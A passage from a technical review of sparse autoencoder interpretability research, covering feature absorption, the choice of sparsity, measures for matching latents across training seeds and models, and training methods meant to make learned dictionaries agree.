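Narrowing the dictionary reduces absorption but increases hedging, so no width avoids both. Matryoshka SAEs face the same tradeoff within a single model, because their smallest nested dictionaries are narrow and must reconstruct activations on their own.

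### The wrong number of active latents

Even an SAE with enough latents can mix features if too few or too many latents are active at a time. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built synthetic activations from 50 correlated features, with 11 active on average. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all 50 features. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. With an L0 of 18, many latents were correct, but others were mixtures.

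At an L0 of 5, the SAE with mixed latents had a mean squared error of 2.73. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave another SAE the true features, and its error at the same L0 was 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity, and here they would choose the mixed latents over the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the correct dictionary is not even a local optimum when L0 is too low. In a smaller test, an SAE that started from the correct dictionary moved away from it when L0 was 1.8 instead of 2.

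Nobody knows the right L0 for a language model, but mixing can be detected because latents that share parts of the same features point in more similar directions. In the synthetic tests, the average cosine similarity between latents of one SAE was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this average rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Across more than 100 tasks, classifiers that used a few latents to detect labelled concepts also did best at an L0 near 200. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most are too sparse.

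The L0 estimate of 200 is rough. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the average cosine was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values, and there may be no single correct one. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed cleaner than at 200 and others more mixed. The first-letter latents did best at an L0 of 25 to 100, so the best L0 also depends on which concepts are used to judge it.

Sparsity can also decide whether specific concepts get entries at all. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for a different outcome, in which one latent for "fruit" replaces those for apple, banana and pear. Suppose *c* specific features are active, and the shared direction leaves out a part of size α from each. Using only the general latent saves *c* − 1 active latents and adds a squared error of α²*c*. It is therefore cheaper when the penalty for each active latent exceeds

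$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 c}{c-1}$$

In all 30 synthetic settings they tried, the switch happened within 15% of this value.

A low *k* therefore makes absorption and mixing more likely, although it also made TopK dictionaries agree better across seeds. The two effects may be linked, because two SAEs trained on the same text are exposed to the same correlations between features and may well learn the same mixtures.

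### Whether the network has the researcher's concept

Shi and colleagues object to the absorption results because "starts with S" is the researcher's concept and may not be one of the network's. The measured rates compare latents with a supervised probe, not with the network's own units. A probe will find a direction that separates S words from the rest whether or not the network treats the first letter as one feature. Shi and colleagues raise the same objection about hedging, since a latent that merges two correlated features is correct if the network merges them too.

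The zeroing experiment partly addresses this by showing that the network's answer depends on the probe's direction within the "short" latent, at least when a prompt asks about spelling. But, as with Einstein and Germany, the network could have an indivisible feature for "short" that points partly towards S, in which case latent 1085 would be an accurate entry. This objection is weaker against the synthetic tests, where the researchers built the general feature into the data and the SAE still absorbed it.

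Absorption makes it hard to label latents in a reference vocabulary. Latent 6510 fires on most S words, but the label "starts with S" would be inaccurate without "except 'short'" and any other exceptions. Those exceptions depend on which more specific latents the dictionary contains, and a wider dictionary may contain more of them. Chanin and colleagues worry most about latents for bias or deception, where a user would take the latent not firing as evidence that the behaviour is absent. Checking for exceptions requires labelled examples of the concept, which could instead be used to train a probe, and probes did better than the latents on first letters.

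### Whether absorption explains the differences between seeds

Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main reason dictionaries disagree across seeds, partly because absorption and overlap both increase with longer training and decrease when more latents are active. Only the effect of width fits this explanation, since wider dictionaries have more absorption and less overlap. They also found no absorption in their own SAEs, but they trained these on MLP outputs, and the test was developed mainly for the residual stream.

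Ghosh and colleagues also found that the amount of training data affected the two problems differently. The share of latents that matched the reference kept rising with more data, but absorption showed no steady trend. SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens often had less absorption than references trained on 500 million.

Another reason for doubt is that the absorbed part is small. Removing the S probe's direction from latent 1085 would leave a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the original. Two dictionaries could therefore differ in whether "short" absorbs "starts with S" and still have nearly identical decoder vectors for "short". A latent that had absorbed many general features might differ more, and so might the detector of a general latent with many exceptions.

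By the same reasoning, high overlap between two dictionaries doesn't guarantee that their entries have the same exceptions. The Gemma Scope results can't show how much the exceptions vary between seeds, because all of those SAEs used the same seed. One could test this directly by training the same SAE from several seeds and comparing which words starting with S fail to activate each S latent.

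## Whether matched entries have the same effect on the network

Two latents for words that begin with S can point in nearly the same direction and still have different exceptions. Whether they count as the same entry depends on how they are used. They match for finding words that begin with S if they fire on the same words, and for removing that information from the network if removing either latent changes the network's output in the same way.

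### Direction, firing and effect

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define a separate measure for each kind of sameness. Let *h*ⱼ be the value of latent *j* on an input and **d**ⱼ its decoder vector, which has length 1. *Decoder similarity* is the familiar decoder cosine. *Activation similarity* compares the latents' values across inputs:

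$$\rho = \frac{\overline{h_j h_k}}{\sqrt{\overline{h_j^2}\cdot\overline{h_k^2}}}$$

A bar marks the average over all inputs. The result is 1 when the two values are always proportional and 0 when the latents never fire together. *Causal similarity* compares the latents' effects on the network's output instead of their values. To measure a latent's effect, one subtracts its contribution, *h*ⱼ**d**ⱼ, from the activation, runs the rest of the network and records how the output changes. Applying the same formula to these changes gives a result between −1 and 1.

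| Similarity | What it compares | What a user can carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder | Directions | The effect of adding the direction to an activation |
| Activation | Values across inputs | A label, or the latent's use as a detector |
| Causal | Changes in output after removal | The edit of removing the latent |

Two latents can match perfectly in direction and not at all in when they fire, or the reverse, even if the SAE reconstructs every activation exactly. Suppose every activation is a multiple *z* of one vector. Two latents could both have that vector as their direction, with one firing when *z* is at most 2 and the other when *z* is larger. Their decoder similarity is 1 and their activation similarity is 0. For the reverse case, suppose every activation is *z* times (1, 1). Latents with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have the value *z*, so they fire identically, but their decoder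 similarity is 0.

When two latents fire also limits how similar their effects can be. If the rest of the network were linear, causal similarity would equal activation similarity multiplied by the cosine between the output changes that the two latents' directions produce. Latents that rarely fire together would then have low causal similarity, whatever their directions.

That second cosine can differ greatly from the decoder cosine. For example, if the first coordinate has no effect on the later layers, the directions (0.995, 0.1) and (0.995, −0.1) have a decoder cosine of 0.98 but opposite effects on the output. Real networks are not linear, so these results are approximations that are most accurate for small removals.

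The measures also disagree on trained SAEs. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five TopK SAEs, each with 64 latents, on TinyStories-1M, a tiny language model for children's stories. Only 1% of latents had a counterpart in another SAE with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, but about 30% had one with an activation similarity that high. Part of this gap arises because *k* = 16, so a quarter of the latents fire on each token and even unrelated latents often fire together. When Suvorikova and colleagues subtracted each latent's average value before comparing activations, the mean similarity of matched pairs fell from 0.57 to 0.48.

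### Letting one latent correspond to several

One-to-one matching can't describe a latent that another SAE has split into several. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore use *optimal transport*, which finds the lowest-cost way to move goods from one set of places to another. Each latent has a share of mass proportional to its *energy*, the average of its squared value. A transport plan moves all the mass from one dictionary's latents to the other's, so that each receiving latent gets exactly its own share. The cost of moving one unit from latent *j* to latent *k* is 2(1 − ρ), which is 0 for latents with proportional values and 2 for latents that never fire together.

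If a latent's energy is split equally among four latents in another SAE, its activation similarity with each is √0.25 = 0.5. None of the four counts as a match at a threshold of 0.7, but the plan assigns a quarter of the latent's mass to each. Similarly, if "short" accounts for a tenth of an S latent's energy and a "short" latent in the other SAE absorbs it, the plan assigns a tenth of the S latent's mass to the "short" latent.

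These fractions hold when the related latents exchange mass only among themselves. In a full dictionary, all latents compete for the same partners, and if a latent has no counterpart, its mass must still be assigned somewhere. A high transport cost is then the only sign of a poor match.

One pair of latents from the small SAEs responds most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, the plan sends 98.75% of the first latent's mass to the second, but this fills only 54.76% of the second's share. The second latent apparently covers more than the first, a difference that a one-to-one match would hide.

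The average cost between seeds was 1.03 on stories about animals and 1.05 on stories about families. Suvorikova and colleagues need a penalty that spreads mass over more partners to compute their confidence intervals, and this penalty raises the cost. Even an SAE compared with itself has a cost of about 0.38. Without the penalty, the cost between seeds is about 0.7, which corresponds to an average activation similarity of about 0.65.

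Suvorikova and colleagues repeated the comparison on TinyStories-33M, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, with SAEs of 3,072 and 6,144 latents. With ten seeds at the smaller width, they found no clear difference in average cost between animal and family stories in any of these models. But the correspondences did change. For each model and width, 55 to 73 of the 120 tested fractions differed significantly between the two kinds of story. A table that translates one dictionary into another may therefore be accurate only for the kind of text used to make it.

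Much of the disagreement came from low-energy latents. In the three larger models, the strongest latents, which together had half the energy, accounted for 16% to 29% of the cost, while the weakest, with only a tenth of the energy, accounted for 28% to 40%. The strongest group contained only 2 to 16 latents, many of them for punctuation and function words, so agreement within it is little evidence of agreement across most of the dictionary. The fractions are also less precise in Pythia, where comparing an SAE with itself assigned less than 30% of its mass to the correct latent.

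#### Labels and replacements

All these experiments used activation similarity, so they are more direct evidence about labels than about edits. In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) tested labels, but they matched latents between layers of one network rather than between seeds. They represented each latent by the set of activations on which it fires most strongly and compared these sets using optimal transport. A language model then described the latents in 100 matched pairs and judged whether the descriptions were similar.

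Between layers 12 and 13 of Gemma-2-2B, 58.6% of the new method's matches had similar descriptions, compared with 20.4% for matching by decoder cosine. Between layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2, the figures were 68.2% and 66.2%. The gap between the methods may be larger in Gemma because its SAEs encode the outputs of feedforward blocks, which can use different directions in each layer, while the GPT-2 SAEs encode the residual stream, which carries directions from one layer to the next. For layers further apart, 17% to 35% of the new method's matches had similar descriptions.

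Cao and colleagues also replaced latents with their matches and measured how well the network predicted text. On the neighbouring Gemma layers, the loss was 2.74784 with matches from their method and 2.74774 with matches from decoder cosine. Their matches had much better labels but did not make better replacements, although such a small difference suggests that the test barely distinguished good matches from bad ones.

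### Removing a latent and its match

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, directly compared the effects of edits. The experiments used DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into vectors.

Li removed one latent's contribution from every image patch at a chosen layer, ran the later layers and recorded the change in the final output, **δ**. Li then started again from the unedited activations, removed the latent's match in an SAE trained from another seed and recorded that change, **δ**′. The *output error* compares the two, summed over the test images:

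$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\boldsymbol{\delta}' - \boldsymbol{\delta}\|^2}{\sum \|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|^2}$$

A pair passes if this error is at most 0.25, so the difference between the two changes can be at most half the size of the original change. A match with the right effect at half strength has an error of exactly 0.25 and just passes. If both changes are the same size, the pair passes when their directions differ by up to about 29 degrees. A match whose removal has no effect has an error of 1.

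Li trained five ReLU SAEs for each of three combinations of network, layer and width. Li then sampled 128 latents from each SAE and paired each latent with one in each of the other four SAEs, using one-to-one matching by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors. This gave 5 × 128 × 4 = 2,560 pairs per combination.

| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
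| Latents in each SAE | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Latents active per patch (L0) | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Share that passes with a limit of 0.1 | 7.5% | 33.7% | 61.1% |
| Share that passes with a limit of 0.5 | 16.3% | 46.3% | 74.9% |
| Pairs with decoder and encoder cosines above 0.7 | 512 | 1,338 | 2,016 |
| Share of those pairs that passes | 59% | 79% | 89% |
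| Latents that pass in all four other SAEs, of 640 | 50 | 211 | 368 |

Li chose the limit of 0.25, but changing it does not affect the order of the settings. The results were nearly the same on 500 new images, where 316, 1,045 and 1,783 pairs passed.

Every pair that passed the output test had both cosines above 0.7, a criterion similar to Paulo and Belrose's strict test for shared latents. But between 11% and 41% of the pairs that met this criterion failed the output test. A count of shared latents can therefore overstate how many edits would carry over to another dictionary.

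Latents that pass in one other SAE tend to pass in the rest. If each SigLIP pair had an independent 41% chance of passing, about 3% of latents would pass in all four other SAEs, but 33% did. Removing one of these latents would have much the same effect in any of the five dictionaries.

#### The controls

Li tried three kinds of false match to see how often a pair would pass without a real counterpart:

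- In SAEs whose decoder vectors stayed at their random starting values while the detectors trained, none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed.
- In SAEs trained on random vectors with the same covariance as the real activations, one of 5,120 pairs passed. Li ran this control in two of the three settings.
- When Li gave latents each other's matches, none of 4,608 pairs passed.

These controls show that a pass is very unlikely to happen by chance. The latent may still not correspond to a real feature of the network, since two SAEs could learn the same mixture of features.

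Another check confirmed that a shared decoder direction is not enough for two latents to have the same effect on the network. Li copied each SAE, left its decoder vectors in place and moved the detectors to different latents. Every latent then had a match with a decoder cosine of 1, but none of the 640 pairs in any setting passed.

#### Why the settings differ

Li had designed the test on DINOv2 at layer 11 with 6,144 latents, where 41% of pairs passed. Halving the width raised the pass rate to 70%, and moving to layer 6 lowered it to 12%. However, the number of latents whose edits carry over hardly changes with width. The pass rates imply about 2,150 in the narrower dictionary and 2,490 in the wider one.

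The low share at layer 6 may have more to do with the number of active latents than with depth. The SAEs there had 552 active latents per patch, far more than in the other settings, and dictionaries with more active latents generally agree less across seeds. Each SAE trained on only 4,000 images, repeated many times. SAEs for language models agree better when they train on more data, so a larger image collection might raise all three figures. Nobody has run the same test on SAEs for a language model.

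A pass is based on the total over many images, so the two edits could still have different effects on particular images. Even a single latent may not have one consistent effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier work in which steering (adding a direction to a network's activations) sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect on the output.

### Predicting which edits carry over

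Running the later layers for every latent is slow, so Li looked for cheaper tests. The *cosine rule* predicts a pass when the decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and the encoder cosine at least 0.71. Li fitted these thresholds on the SAEs used to design the test. The *layer rule* compares the two latents' contributions at the layer where the edit takes place and predicts a pass if their error there is at most 0.25. That error depends on three quantities:

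$$\text{layer error} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here *c* is the decoder cosine, ρ is the activation similarity, and *r* is the size of the match's values relative to the original's. The error is smallest when *r* equals *c*ρ, so it can be 0.25 or less only if *c*ρ is at least 0.866. Two latents with a decoder cosine of 0.7, the usual threshold, therefore contribute too differently to pass at this layer, even if they fire identically.

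| Wrong predictions, of 2,560 | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine rule | 57 | 66 | 86 |
| Layer rule | 34 | 23 | 34 |

Both rules are accurate, though the figures for layer 6 overstate this, because so few pairs pass there that always predicting failure would be wrong on only 304. Most of the cosine rule's errors were predictions of failure for pairs that passed, which is the safer mistake for someone planning an edit. Li added the layer rule after seeing the results, but it also made fewer errors than the cosine rule on new images and on a second sample of latents.

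The output test might then seem unnecessary. On DINOv2 at layer 6, it takes about 1.08 seconds per pair, compared with 0.01 for the layer rule. Li planned in advance to check whether the output test's results on two halves of the images agreed with each other more than with the cosine rule's results, by a clear margin. The output test met this standard in only one setting, by a single pair, and in none on the new images.

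Still, on every set of images, the same pair matched well at the edited layer but its two entries had different effects on the output. On the last set, its layer error was 0.178 and its output error was 0.451. Li suggests screening pairs with the rules that need less compute and running the output test when the final effect matters. Running the output test only where the two rules disagree would mean testing 37 to 68 pairs per setting, and 13 to 27 wrong predictions would remain.

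Li also checked whether latents that pass keep their labels. The labels came from outlines of objects in the images, but more than nine in ten latents did not fit any object category well enough to get one. Among the few pairs in which both latents had a label, the two labels matched in all 201 pairs that passed and in 29 of the 30 that failed. The sample is too small to settle the question, but it suggests that a broad label such as an object's name can carry over when an edit does not.

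### Whether several latents do better than one

A match could fail because the second SAE has split the latent into several, so Li tested two ways of combining the second SAE's latents. One sums at most eight of them, choosing each to bring the sum closer to the original latent's contribution. The other uses ridge regression to fit a weighted sum of all of them.

| Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
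|---|---|---|---|
| Single match | 304 | 1,057 | 1,790 |
| Up to eight latents | 304 | 1,058 | 1,795 |
| Weighted sum of all latents | 345 | 1,104 | 1,852 |

Adding the parts together made almost none of the failed pairs pass, so splitting explains little of the disagreement between these same-width SAEs. The weighted sums helped slightly more, but mainly with latents that already had a close match. Among pairs with either cosine at or below 0.7, the weighted sums passed in at most 11 cases per setting.

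A fixed weighted sum can fail even if Gerasimov and colleagues are right about unstable latents, and different seeds represent the same region with different directions. In the earlier example, three latents cover a plane in one dictionary, and the same three, turned by 60 degrees, cover it in another. When an activation points along one of the new directions, only that new latent fires, while two old latents share the activation. No fixed weighting of the new latents can isolate one old latent's contribution on every input.

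Removing all three latents in either dictionary would subtract the activation's whole component in the plane. An edit might therefore have the same effect in both dictionaries for a group of latents even when it does not for any single one. This fits the result from the neutrino network, where removing a family of latents had a more consistent effect across seeds than removing one. Li's combinations substitute for a single latent, so no one has yet tested removing whole groups from both SAEs on these image networks.

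### Similar spaces in different language models

Latents in two dictionaries for the same network share a coordinate system, so researchers can compare their directions directly. Different networks have different coordinates and often different numbers of dimensions, so Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for similarities in how the latents are arranged relative to one another. For example, the latents for "king", "queen" and "prince" might form a triangle of the same shape in two networks, but rotated.

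They ran the same text through both networks and paired each latent with the one in the other SAE whose activity correlated with it most strongly. They dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs without a shared word among their top tokens, and cases where several latents had the same partner. They then applied two measures to the decoder vectors of the remaining pairs:

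- *Singular value canonical correlation analysis* (SVCCA) reduces each set of vectors to its main directions. It then finds linear combinations in the two spaces that correlate as strongly as possible across the pairs, and averages those correlations.
- *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) lists the distances between all latents within each dictionary and checks whether the two lists have a similar order.

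For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired latents. The RSA score was only 0.195, though random pairs scored close to zero. SVCCA can stretch and combine directions to make the spaces fit, while RSA requires the distances between latents to agree. The two dictionaries are therefore arranged in related ways, but their detailed geometry differs a good deal.

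Lan and colleagues also compared latents for particular subjects. Between the middle layers of Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, 24 latents for emotions scored 0.83 on SVCCA, and 32 latents for countries scored 0.72. Random pairings within these groups scored about 0.15. Between two generations of Gemma, the emotion latents scored 0.60, but the country latents scored 0.39, which was not significantly above chance.

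The high scores apply only to the pairs that the filters kept, usually 10% to 30% of the total. Lan and colleagues found that removing the punctuation-like pairs raised the scores substantially. For Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, they kept only 7% of the pairs and obtained an SVCCA score of 0.3. The networks in each comparison also had to divide text into the same tokens. Scores for the first layer were never significantly above chance.

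A random-weight control supports the view that the similarity comes from what the networks learned. SAEs for Pythia-70M and for a copy with random weights scored very low, and only about 1% of pairs survived the filters. Scores also depend on the quality of the SAEs. Two SAEs trained from different seeds on the same layer of Pythia-70M had an average SVCCA score of 0.376, well below the score for the two Gemma models. Lan and colleagues trained these SAEs on only 100 million tokens, about 1% of the data used for the public Pythia SAEs. On a one-layer model for children's stories, SAEs from two seeds scored 0.73, or 0.94 after filtering.

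Lan and colleagues suggest that a similar arrangement could let researchers transfer steering directions between networks with a suitable transformation, but they did not test this. A high SVCCA score means that a linear map fits well on average for the latents that survived the filters, and the map could still send a particular direction to the wrong place. The map also doesn't provide a detector, so researchers could use it to decide where in the second network to look for a concept, but they would still have to label whatever is there and test any edit again.

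## Training methods meant to make dictionaries agree

Researchers have tried to make dictionaries trained from different seeds more alike by constraining the dictionary, penalising large weights, ordering the latents, combining several runs and replacing single latents with groups. Most of these methods raise at least one measure of agreement. If the runs started far apart and converged on the same dictionary, this suggests that the activations determine it. But runs that start close together and stay there can agree on almost any dictionary.

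### Dictionaries built from data points

An ordinary SAE can place a decoder vector anywhere. Fel and colleagues proposed *archetypal SAEs* in 2025, which have to build each decoder vector from real activations. A clustering algorithm, k-means, first sorts the activations into clusters and returns the centre of each. Every decoder vector is then a weighted average of these centres:

$$D = WC$$

Here the rows of *C* are the centres, the rows of *D* are the decoder vectors, and each row of *W* holds non-negative weights that sum to 1. With centres at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), a decoder vector can be (0.5, 0.5) but not (2, 2), which lies outside the triangle formed by the centres. A relaxed version lets each decoder vector move a limited distance from its weighted average of the centres.

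Fel and colleagues reported that archetypal SAEs learned more similar dictionaries across runs. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, traced the improvement to how the dictionaries are initialized. In the public implementation, each latent starts as one cluster centre and every run uses the same centres, so the dictionaries are identical before training. The ordinary SAEs in the comparison start from unrelated random directions.

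To separate the two effects, Brzozowski and Chung initialized an ordinary TopK SAE with k-means in the same way. The table shows the average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching, with explained variance in brackets, for patches of rabbit photographs in DINOv2 and for text in Pythia-160M.

| SAE | DINOv2 | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK, random start | 0.57 (0.573) | 0.80 (0.937) |
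| Archetypal, k-means start | 0.76 (0.542) | 0.83 (0.758) |
| Ordinary TopK, k-means start | 0.93 (0.570) | 0.89 (0.914) |

Ordinary SAEs with the k-means start agree with each other better than archetypal SAEs do, and they also reconstruct better. On Pythia, the archetypal constraint lowers explained variance by about 18 percentage points compared with the random start. Gerasimov and colleagues left archetypal SAEs out of their comparison because they couldn't get them to reconstruct competitively on text.

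Brzozowski and Chung also tested whether the constraint makes separate runs converge. They gave each archetypal run random weights *W*, so the dictionaries started far apart, and tracked the average cosine distance to the nearest match. It fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs. They call this convergence *stabilization*, as distinct from *stability*, which only requires the finished dictionaries to agree.

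The test somewhat disadvantages archetypal SAEs. A random average of thousands of centres tends to lie near the middle of the data, which may be a poor place to start, and 50 million tokens is a short run. A fairer test would keep the k-means start but run the clustering separately for each seed, on different samples of activations. The experiments also covered only one class of image and one layer of one language model, without a search over settings.

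The way Fel and colleagues measured agreement may have raised their scores too. If a network's activations average (10, 0), the dictionary entries (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. Subtracting the average turns them into (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Brzozowski and Chung found that different cluster centres in Pythia had an average cosine of 0.36 before the average was subtracted and 0.002 after. Fel and colleagues' paper describes a standardisation step that would remove the problem, but Brzozowski and Chung did not find it in the public code.

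### Penalties and constraints on the weights

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda_w\left(\|E\|^2 + \|D\|^2\right)$$

They also fixed every decoder vector at length 1, so the second part of the penalty is constant and only the detectors shrink. If a latent does little for reconstruction, its detector can shrink to zero.

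The experiment used TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on Pythia-70M from three seeds. Without the penalty, fewer than 2% of live latents passed the strict test for shared latents. With it, about 35% did, but only 1,699 latents were still alive at *k* = 40. These figures imply that the number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to about 600, so the penalty did more than remove unmatched latents.

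An SAE with 1,700 latents and no penalty might have done just as well, since narrower dictionaries usually overlap more. Jedryszek and Crook suspect it would have learned similar features but left that comparison to later work. Their baseline was also unusually poor, with fewer than 10% of its latents having a decoder match at 0.7. Lim and colleagues found that about 64% of latents were stable on the same network, using half as many latents, *k* = 64 and a billion training tokens.

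The surviving latents seemed more useful for steering. Adding a latent's direction changed the generated text towards its label in 13.0% of trials with the penalised SAE, compared with 6.3% with the ordinary one. These figures include only latents with a usable explanation, which were all 300 sampled from the ordinary SAE but only 185 of the 300 sampled from the penalised one. Counting the unexplained latents as failures lowers the penalised SAE's success rate to 8%. Penalised SAEs were often among the best trade-offs on a benchmark that includes how well the network still predicts text, so the penalty need not worsen reconstruction much.

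#### Aligning each detector with its direction

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) starts from the observation that a single latent with detector **e** and direction **d** can reproduce **x** exactly only if **e** · **d** = 1, because **x** must be a multiple of **d** and the detector must return that multiple. In ordinary SAEs, this product is near 1 for many latents but near 0 for a second cluster, whose latents tend to be harder to explain.

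*Aligned training* enforces the condition for every latent. It trains a free vector **a** and computes the detector from it:

$$\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{a} + \frac{1 - \mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\|\mathbf{d}\|^2}\,\mathbf{d}$$

For example, with **d** = (0.6, 0.8) and **a** = (1, 0), the product **a** · **d** is 0.6. Adding 0.4**d** gives the detector (1.24, 0.32), whose product with **d** is 1.

On Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, aligned SAEs reconstructed activations better than ordinary ones at the same sparsity. In small ReLU SAEs, alignment reduced the share of dead latents from about 20% to almost zero. Aligned SAEs also agreed better across seeds throughout training, though Brzozowski and Chung plot this gap without stating its size. Dead latents could explain part of the gap, because their directions are close to random and lower the ordinary SAEs' average agreement. Comparing only live latents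 would show how much of the gap remains. A stricter constraint, which makes each detector equal to its direction, also reduces dead latents but worsens reconstruction.

The condition still allows more than one decomposition of the same activation, because it fixes how a detector responds to its own direction but not how it responds to the others. In the toy dictionary of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the original detectors satisfy the condition and split (2.2, 1.6) into the first and third entries. The detectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−3, 3.5) also satisfy it, but they split the same activation into the first and second entries.

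#### Reweighting the error

Gerasimov and colleagues gave more weight to errors in directions where the activations vary little. Ordinary training weights errors equally in every direction, so these directions hardly affect the loss, and different runs may represent them differently. The change produced fewer unstable latents but substantially lowered explained variance. This is expected, because training on the new loss gives up accuracy in the directions where the activations vary most.

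### Putting latents in order

An SAE's latents normally have no order. Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, divide the dictionary into nested parts, such as the first 1,000 latents, the first 4,000 and all 16,000. Each part has to reconstruct the activation on its own:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} p_\ell\, \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:\ell}\|^2$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:\ell}$ is the reconstruction from the first ℓ latents, and $p_\ell$ is the weight of that part.

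This discourages absorption but increases hedging. Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is among the first 1,000 and the one for "short" is not. If the general latent doesn't fire on "short", the smallest part of the dictionary can't represent the first letter, and its error rises. Training therefore pushes the general latent to fire on all words that start with S.

Wang and colleagues extended this idea with *ordered SAEs*, in which each latent is its own group. Swapping two latents then changes the loss, which it doesn't within a Matryoshka group, so the order should also be the same from run to run. The table compares the other designs with TopK on Wang and colleagues' synthetic test. "Order" is the rank correlation between the learned order and the true order by frequency.

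| SAE | Agreement across seeds | Recovery of true features | Order | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.026 |
| Matryoshka, fixed parts | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.034 |
| Matryoshka, random parts | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.031 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.007 |

The ordered SAE does best on every measure. Its low error surprised Wang and colleagues, because an extra constraint should make reconstruction harder, so they ran another synthetic test. In that test, ordered SAEs still did better on order, but their agreement was similar to that of other designs and their error was higher.

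On Gemma-2-2B the gains were even smaller. Ordered SAEs with 4,096 latents reached an order correlation between seeds of almost 0.8, compared with around 0.5 for Matryoshka SAEs with fixed parts, but their average agreement over the whole dictionary was lower than for either Matryoshka version. They beat the version with random parts only on the early latents, up to somewhere between the 1,024th and the 2,048th. Their reconstructions were also slightly worse, so Wang and colleagues compared checkpoints with similar error.

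Wang and colleagues offer a proof that, if the true dictionary meets the spark condition, the best solution to the ordered loss is that dictionary in order of frequency. The proof appears to have a gap, because it assumes that adjusting the last latent alone can reduce any remaining error, which isn't always true. Hedging also gives a reason to doubt the result. If an SAE has the true dictionary, tilting its first latent by a small angle θ towards features that often accompany it raises the error of the full dictionary in proportion to θ², but lowers the error of the first latent on its own in proportion to θ. A small enough tilt therefore reduces the total loss, so the true dictionary is not the best solution.

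The two methods help with different problems:

| | Matryoshka SAEs | Ordered SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Lowest of seven designs in Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark | No published test |
| Width dependence | The smaller dictionaries are part of the larger one | The same, at every width |
| Seed dependence | Worse than BatchTopK in Song and colleagues' comparison | Better for early latents, worse overall |

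The entry on width applies only within a single Matryoshka SAE, where users can switch between sizes without losing any latents. An SAE with a larger maximum width has to be trained from scratch, and its first 1,000 latents are not guaranteed to match those of the original.

### Using several runs

Jedryszek and Crook describe *mutual feature regularization*, a 2024 method by Marks and colleagues that trains several SAEs together and rewards similarity between their latents. It is based on the idea that a feature is more likely to be real if several SAEs learn it. Training two SAEs doubles the compute required.

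The reward makes agreement within the pair hard to interpret, because two SAEs that influence each other during training could converge on an arbitrary set of shared features. A more informative test would train two such pairs separately and compare an SAE from one pair with an SAE from the other.

A related method by Martin-Linares and Ling trains SAEs one after another. After each round, it keeps the latents that contribute most to the network's predictions and copies their frozen detectors into the next SAE. Jedryszek and Crook report that this produced a core of 197 latents out of about 65,000. The core persists partly by design, because later rounds cannot change these detectors.

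Ensembles combine the outputs of separate SAEs without changing them. Gerasimov and colleagues describe the simplest version, by Gadgil and colleagues, as joining the latents from all the runs. This keeps rare latents that a single run might have missed, but it also keeps a copy of each common latent from every run.

#### A dictionary of recurring latents

Gerasimov and colleagues built a more compact dictionary from their GPT-2 runs:

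1. Go through the latents of all the source SAEs in turn. Add each to a pool unless its decoder cosine with a latent already there is 0.7 or more.
2. Work out the reappearance probability of every latent in the pool.
3. Start a new SAE from the 16,384 most probable latents.
4. Train it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

The pooled dictionary had nearly the same explained variance as an ordinary SAE and many fewer unstable latents. It needed only a modest number of source SAEs. A dictionary of the least probable latents did worse than an SAE trained from random weights on the same 2 million tokens. The pooled dictionary did better on two of four benchmark measures and worse on the other two.

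| Measure | Ordinary TopK | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting labelled concepts with one latent | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Accuracy of automatic explanations | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Removing a misleading cue from a classifier | 0.269 | 0.258 |
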